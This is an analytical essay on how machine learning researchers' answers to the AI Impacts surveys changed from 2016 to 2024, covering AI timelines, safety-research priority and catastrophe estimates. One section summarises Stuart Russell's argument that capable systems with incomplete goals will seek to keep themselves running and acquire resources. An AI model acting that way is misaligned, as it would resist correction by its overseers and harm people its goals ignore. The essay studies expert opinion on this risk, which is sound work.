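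Answers to the question are probably biased somewhat towards the second half. Researchers tend to know recent work in their area better than work published when they were beginners. They may also leave areas that stop advancing, so that those who remain to answer are in areas that are doing well. In 2017, Grace and colleagues described the result as a judgement about the whole field of machine learning, but respondents had judged only their own areas.

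The same group estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues used these estimates to project how long each area would take to reach that level at a constant pace, and the median projection in 2023 was 19 years. Their published formula divides the time worked by the fraction covered. For someone who has seen 20% of the distance covered in five years, the formula gives 25 years, including the five that have already passed. If they applied the formula as printed, the time remaining is shorter than they report. The projection is also a weak guide to HLMI, because some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines could match people at every task without perfecting every method.

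### How much priority safety research should get

AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The answers showed one of the survey's clearest changes from 2016.

| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
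| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The share of respondents who wanted AI safety research prioritized more or much more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. AI Impacts' original page gives 69%, but the difference may only be rounding, since its rounded figures for "more" and "much more" also add up to 68%. The rise is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. "Much more" answers rose from about 23 of 167 people to about 87 of 263.

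The share answering "more" could have stayed at 35% without anyone jumping straight from "about the same" to "much more". This would happen if nearly a fifth of researchers moved from "about the same" to "more" and as many moved from "more" to "much more".

The share who wanted less safety research barely changed, from 13% in 2016 to 11% in 2022. Support for more grew mainly because fewer respondents chose the neutral answer. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted more, almost the same share as in 2022, although ChatGPT had been released between the two surveys.

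### What counted as safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as AI-related research that is "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. It excluded any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway. It gave four examples:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, in order to make them safer and more robust
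- research on long-term existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only one of these examples concerns threats to humanity as a whole. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction could still answer "much more" because hospitals need systems whose decisions doctors can check. The 68% therefore shows support for a wide range of work on making AI safe and beneficial, not how many respondents fear a catastrophe.

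The wording also made it easy to favor more safety research, because AI Impacts didn't say what society would have to give up for it. Researchers might have answered differently if the money had to come from their own grants.

The broad definition of safety research can't by itself explain the rise in support since 2016, because both surveys used the same definition and examples. But respondents may have pictured different work when they read it. If interpretability had become a more familiar part of machine learning by 2022, the same wording could have attracted more support without any greater concern about existential risk.

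In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested whether the examples in the definition affected the answers. They gave half of the respondents a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant difference between the halves (p = 0.56). This suggests that adding one example to an already broad definition makes little difference. It doesn't show how people would answer if the question covered only existential risk. AI Impacts could find out by giving a random group only that example.

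### Russell's argument about incomplete goals

A more specific set of questions concerned an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions while pursuing goals that leave out something people care about. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

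AI Impacts quoted Russell's mathematical version of the argument. If a system controls n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a company might tell a system to deliver parcels as quickly and cheaply as possible. The system's choices also affect pedestrians' safety, but the goal doesn't mention it. If driving faster improves the score and danger never lowers it, the highest-scoring plan is to drive as fast as the vehicles can go. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

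Respondents then judged how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on now, and how hard it was. The 2016 answers come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Answer | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
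| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Value of working on it today, compared with other AI problems | Much less | 22% | 10% |
| | Less | 41% | 30% |
| | The same | 28% | 33% |
| | More | 7% | 19% |
| | Much more | 1.4% | 8% |
| Difficulty, compared with other AI problems | Much easier | 7% | 5% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% |
| | The same | 42% | 29% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% |

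In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. The share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems rose from 8% to 27%, and the share who thought it harder rose from 33% to 57%.

The median answer moved up one step on all three questions between 2016 and 2022. Respondents' view of the problem went from moderately important to very important, from as hard as other problems to harder, and from less valuable to work on than other problems to equally valuable.

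The questionnaires used the same quotation and answer options in both years. The 2017 paper shortens "very important" to "important" in its table, which could make the surveys look less comparable than they are. In both years, respondents read a vivid case for the problem and no reply to it. This may have raised the importance ratings, but it is unlikely to explain the increase between the surveys.

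A researcher can consistently call a problem very important and still prioritize something else. Some may expect machines that could cause this kind of disaster to be decades away, and prefer to wait until researchers know how those machines will work. Others may think the problem is too hard to make progress on yet, though its difficulty could also be a reason to start early. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to choose between these reasons for waiting.

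Respondents were comparing the problem with other problems in AI, including the ones they had chosen for their own careers, so "more valuable" was a fairly high bar. In 2022, 60% of respondents answered "as valuable", "more" or "much more", compared with 36% in 2016.

Based on the 2016 results, AI Impacts wrote that there was "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". That overstated the support, since 63% of respondents thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems. The description fits the 2022 answers better, though 40% still thought the problem was less valuable.

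Although the 2022 survey found support for safety research, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents may have been thinking of worries very different from Russell's. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what the main misunderstandings were, the most common kind of answer was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress.

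## Which answers moved, which did not, and why

Between 2016 and 2022, machine learning researchers became much more supportive of AI safety research, but their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the median probability they gave the worst outcome hardly changed. The table compares the main answers, and its last column gives a rough judgement of whether each change is too large to be sampling error.

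| Answer | Change from 2016 to 2022 | Too large for chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 1 year earlier | No |
| Year with an even chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | 26 years later | Doubtful |
| Median dates for the 32 tasks | 27 later, 5 earlier; median shift 3 years later | Yes |
| Extremely bad outcome, median chance | None | No change |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean chance | Up 5 points | Yes |
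| Extremely good outcome, median chance | Down 10 points | Doubtful |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 or 30 years of HLMI, median chances | None | No change |
| Machines vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI, median chance | Up 10 points | Doubtful |
| Intelligence explosion argument has at least an "about even" chance | Up 3 points | No |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | Up 19 points | Yes |
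| AI safety research deserves more priority | Up 19 points | Yes |

If each task's date were equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of the others, 27 or more of the 32 would move later less than once in 10,000 tries. The true probability is higher because each respondent answered for several tasks, so the dates tend to move together.

Some of the apparent stability comes from the choice of statistic. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome rose by more than half, while the median did not change.

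The expected wait, counted from the year of each survey, shortened between 2016 and 2022 by about three years for the typical task and about seven years for HLMI. Only the wait for FAOL grew, by 20 years.

### What a change of mind would look like

Researchers may have changed their minds after six more years of progress, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Many respondents may also have had no settled opinion and made up an answer when they saw the question. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

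If researchers changed their minds, answers to related questions should have moved together, and the answers about danger did. Respondents in 2022 gave the worst outcome a higher mean probability than in 2016, took Russell's problem more seriously and wanted more safety research.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved closer, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved further away, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. A single change of view about the speed of AI doesn't easily explain both shifts. Either the FAOL shift is mostly chance, or respondents had different things in mind when they answered the two questions.

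### How much new respondents could explain

Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner in all three surveys, so a rise in their share could have made the average date earlier.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when the 2019 survey's researchers recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Combining the two groups gives about 25% for all 2016 respondents. Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues compared by region in 2023, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia.

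An increase of about 13 percentage points in the share of respondents educated in Asia would shorten the average predicted wait by 13% of the difference between the groups. That difference was 11 years in 2023, when Grace and colleagues compared Asia with everywhere else, and 44 years in 2016, when the comparison was with North America alone. The change in where respondents were educated could therefore have shortened the wait by about one and a half to six years.

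If most of that change had happened by 2022, it could explain a good part of the seven-year shift toward an earlier HLMI date. At the upper end of the estimate, researchers of the same background would have moved the HLMI date about five years later, which would match the change in most of the task forecasts. Grace and colleagues do not give the 2022 share, so this is only a possibility.

The 2019 survey found a similar regional difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers educated in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than researchers educated in North America did, but this seems to treat a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient of −0.47 in its simplest model means about 38% shorter. The paper also warns that none of its regression results would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

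Regional differences don't explain the answers about good and bad outcomes well. In 2023, the median chance of an extremely good outcome was 15% among people who had studied in Asia and 10% among those who had studied in North America. More Asian-educated respondents should therefore have raised the median in 2022, but it fell by half from 2016.

New respondents could explain more of the increased support for safety research. At least four in five of the authors eligible in 2022 had not been eligible in 2016. If the remaining fifth still answered as the 2016 respondents had, with 49% wanting more priority for safety, the overall figure would reach 68% if 73% of the newcomers wanted it. The field's opinion would then have changed because new researchers joined, even if no one had changed their mind.

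Some indirect evidence supports this. In 2023, researchers with at least 20 years in their field were less likely than respondents as a whole to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. But the difference was only ten percentage points, so recruitment probably explains only part of the rise.

### The people who answered twice

Comparing the same people's answers in 2016 and 2022 would show whether researchers changed their minds or whether different researchers responded. Alexander counts 45 people who answered both surveys, but Grace and colleagues report no such comparison for them in the 2025 paper.

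We could conclude little from such results because the groups would be small. If the 45 had received questions in the same proportions as everyone else in 2016, about 33 of them would have a 2016 answer about HLMI, 12 about FAOL and 21 about safety research, minus any who quit early. A rise of 19 percentage points in the group of 21 would amount to four people.

The 2019 survey provides the only published comparison of the same people's forecasts over time. Of the 352 people who had answered in 2016, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. People contacted for the first time in 2019 got a new definition of HLMI, but these 49 got the 2016 definition again, so a change of definition can't explain any change in their answers.

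The panel's forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 when asked in 2016 to 2076 when asked in 2019, a change that was not statistically significant. The expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. Had it stayed at 46 years, the forecast would have moved only to 2065. If the shift is real, these researchers had become more doubtful about HLMI.

The shift may not reflect a real change of mind. When *Forecasting AI Progress* tested the two framings separately, answers had changed significantly among people who gave probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave years (p = 0.86). A real change of mind should appear in both groups, because the framings were assigned at random. But with only 49 people split between the groups, the difference could be noise.

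The panel also suggests that the average can stay steady while some respondents' forecasts change. People contacted for the first time in 2019 put HLMI at 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the same averaging method gives for the 2016 survey. Former respondents may have moved their forecasts later while newcomers kept the average steady. However, the newcomers' definition was easier to meet, which should by itself produce an earlier date. Machines only had to do "almost all" economically relevant tasks better than the median worker.

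### Answers made up on the spot

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no forecast until the survey asked for one. As an example, Alexander cites a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. The choice of word could have changed the answers only of people without strong convictions.

AI researchers are in a similar position on HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when it would arrive. The large differences between framings are what you would expect from people who haven't thought a great deal about the question.

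Their forecasts also fit together poorly. In the 2019 survey, people who expected HLMI early were not noticeably more likely to expect early dates for milestones such as writing a bestseller or folding laundry. Two versions of a test for this relationship gave p-values of 0.70 and 0.79. Anyone reasoning from a general view of how fast AI is advancing should expect HLMI and the milestones both early or both late.

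In 2019, researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey set a stricter condition. It asked when AI would have publicly achieved each milestone, while the 2016 survey asked when a leading lab could achieve it. In 2022, however, respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for 27 of 32 tasks. If both results reflect real beliefs, researchers became more optimistic about AI's progress by 2019 and less optimistic by 2022, even though OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared between those two surveys.

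The 2019 survey may have produced earlier dates because some of its questions covered shorter periods. It asked half of its respondents for the chance of each milestone within 1, 5 and 10 years, while AI Impacts asked about 10, 20 and 50 years. People who improvise their answers may spread their probabilities over whatever years they see.

The two broadest forecasts don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which people always say an event is the same number of years away. If that were true, both forecasts would have given dates six years later in 2022 than in 2016, and neither did.

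The idea that respondents improvised their answers also doesn't easily explain the change on safety research. The wording was the same in both years, so improvised answers should have produced about the same average unless something had changed what came to respondents' minds. Perhaps AI risk had become a more familiar and respectable subject by 2022, and people without a firm view found it easier to tick "more". This is hard to distinguish from a change of mind. AI Impacts could test how firm the answers are by asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later, before much new evidence could appear. If individual answers changed a lot, most were probably improvised.

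### The 2023 survey as a second test

The 2023 survey repeated the same questions about 14 months later, which left much less time for the field's membership to change. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six years.

Adding four publication venues did not cause the forecasts to move. Grace and colleagues report a difference of a quarter of a year in the HLMI date between authors from the original two conferences and "the others", but they do not make clear whether "the others" means authors from the new venues or the full sample. Even if it means the full sample, authors from the original and new venues differed by only about seven months. For FAOL the difference was six years, or 15 if "the others" means the full sample, while the forecast moved by 48 years.

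A change in where respondents had studied can't explain it either. Given the 11-year difference found in 2023, the date would be only 11 years earlier even if the share of respondents educated in Asia had gone from zero to 100%.

Grace and colleagues also measured how far the waits fell among people who answered in years by comparing trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers.

| Forecast | Fall in average wait, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
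|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| A job among the last to be automated | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |

Long waits can fall by more years than short ones, so the size of the larger changes means little by itself. The row for truck drivers is more informative because the wait for driverless trucks stayed the same. If excitement about AI had made everything seem closer, that wait should have fallen too.

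The forecasts for narrow tasks also changed selectively. The expected wait fell significantly for seven of the 32 tasks, while chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Five of the seven involve language or speech, such as transcribing a recording or answering open-ended questions, compared with about a third of all 32. The expected waits for folding laundry, building Lego sets and proving publishable theorems hardly changed. Respondents seem to have looked at what ChatGPT and similar systems could do and revised the forecasts most relevant to those abilities.

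This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that researchers changed their minds. But it comes from 2023 and doesn't show that they also did so between 2016 and 2022. It also doesn't mean their forecasts had become well thought out, since their HLMI dates still differed by 17 years between the two framings.

### Why extreme answers fell but extinction answers did not

In 2023, the mean chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while answers to the two extinction questions stayed about the same. None of the explanations fits this result well.

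Few people answered the extinction questions in 2022, but there were enough answers to reveal a fall of five points. Weighting the two questions by their precision gives an average change of about 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about three points.

A change in who took part should have affected the answers to both kinds of question. The people who answered the extinction questions in 2022 had nearly reached the end of the survey, and nearly all of them must have answered the impact question earlier. If the people who stayed that long were unusually worried, both sets of answers would have been too high in 2022, and both should have fallen in 2023, when hardly anyone quit. This weakens early quitting as an explanation for the fall. The same argument applies to the new venues and the $50 payments.

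The impact answers in 2022 look unusual, since the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 7% in 2019 and 9% in both 2016 and 2023. The new definition of HLMI probably doesn't explain the low 2019 figure, because people who received the old definition that year rated HLMI's overall impact about the same as those who received the new one. The extinction questions were new in 2022, so nobody can check whether answers to them would also have been lower in earlier years.

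The extinction questions did not assume HLMI, so answers to them might have stayed the same if respondents had become surer that HLMI would exist while thinking it less dangerous. But to offset a fall from 14% to 9%, the chance of HLMI ever existing would have to rise by more than half, for instance from 60% to 93%, which is a very large shift for 14 months.

The 2023 questionnaire also changed what came before the impact question. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the survey first asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality. Thinking about these problems could have led people to put more weight on moderately bad outcomes and less on extremely bad ones. It might have had less effect on the extinction questions, which came at the end and asked about one specific catastrophe.

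This can't be the whole explanation. If the other half of respondents still averaged 14%, those who saw the everyday risks would have had to average 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. The survey randomly selected who saw these risks, so comparing the two halves in the public data would show how large the effect was.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in 2024 and has published the results. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the early dates forecast in the 2023 survey were not a brief reaction to ChatGPT. But "sooner than we thought" could mean sooner than in the 2023 survey or sooner than in the older ones, and only the first would suggest that opinion was still moving.

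AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had more respondents (2,778). The FAQ mentions "tens of thousands" of people who did not respond in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, fewer than 8% of those invited took part, about half the 2023 rate. Differences in who responded could therefore explain more of the change in answers from 2023 to 2024 than of the change from 2022 to 2023.
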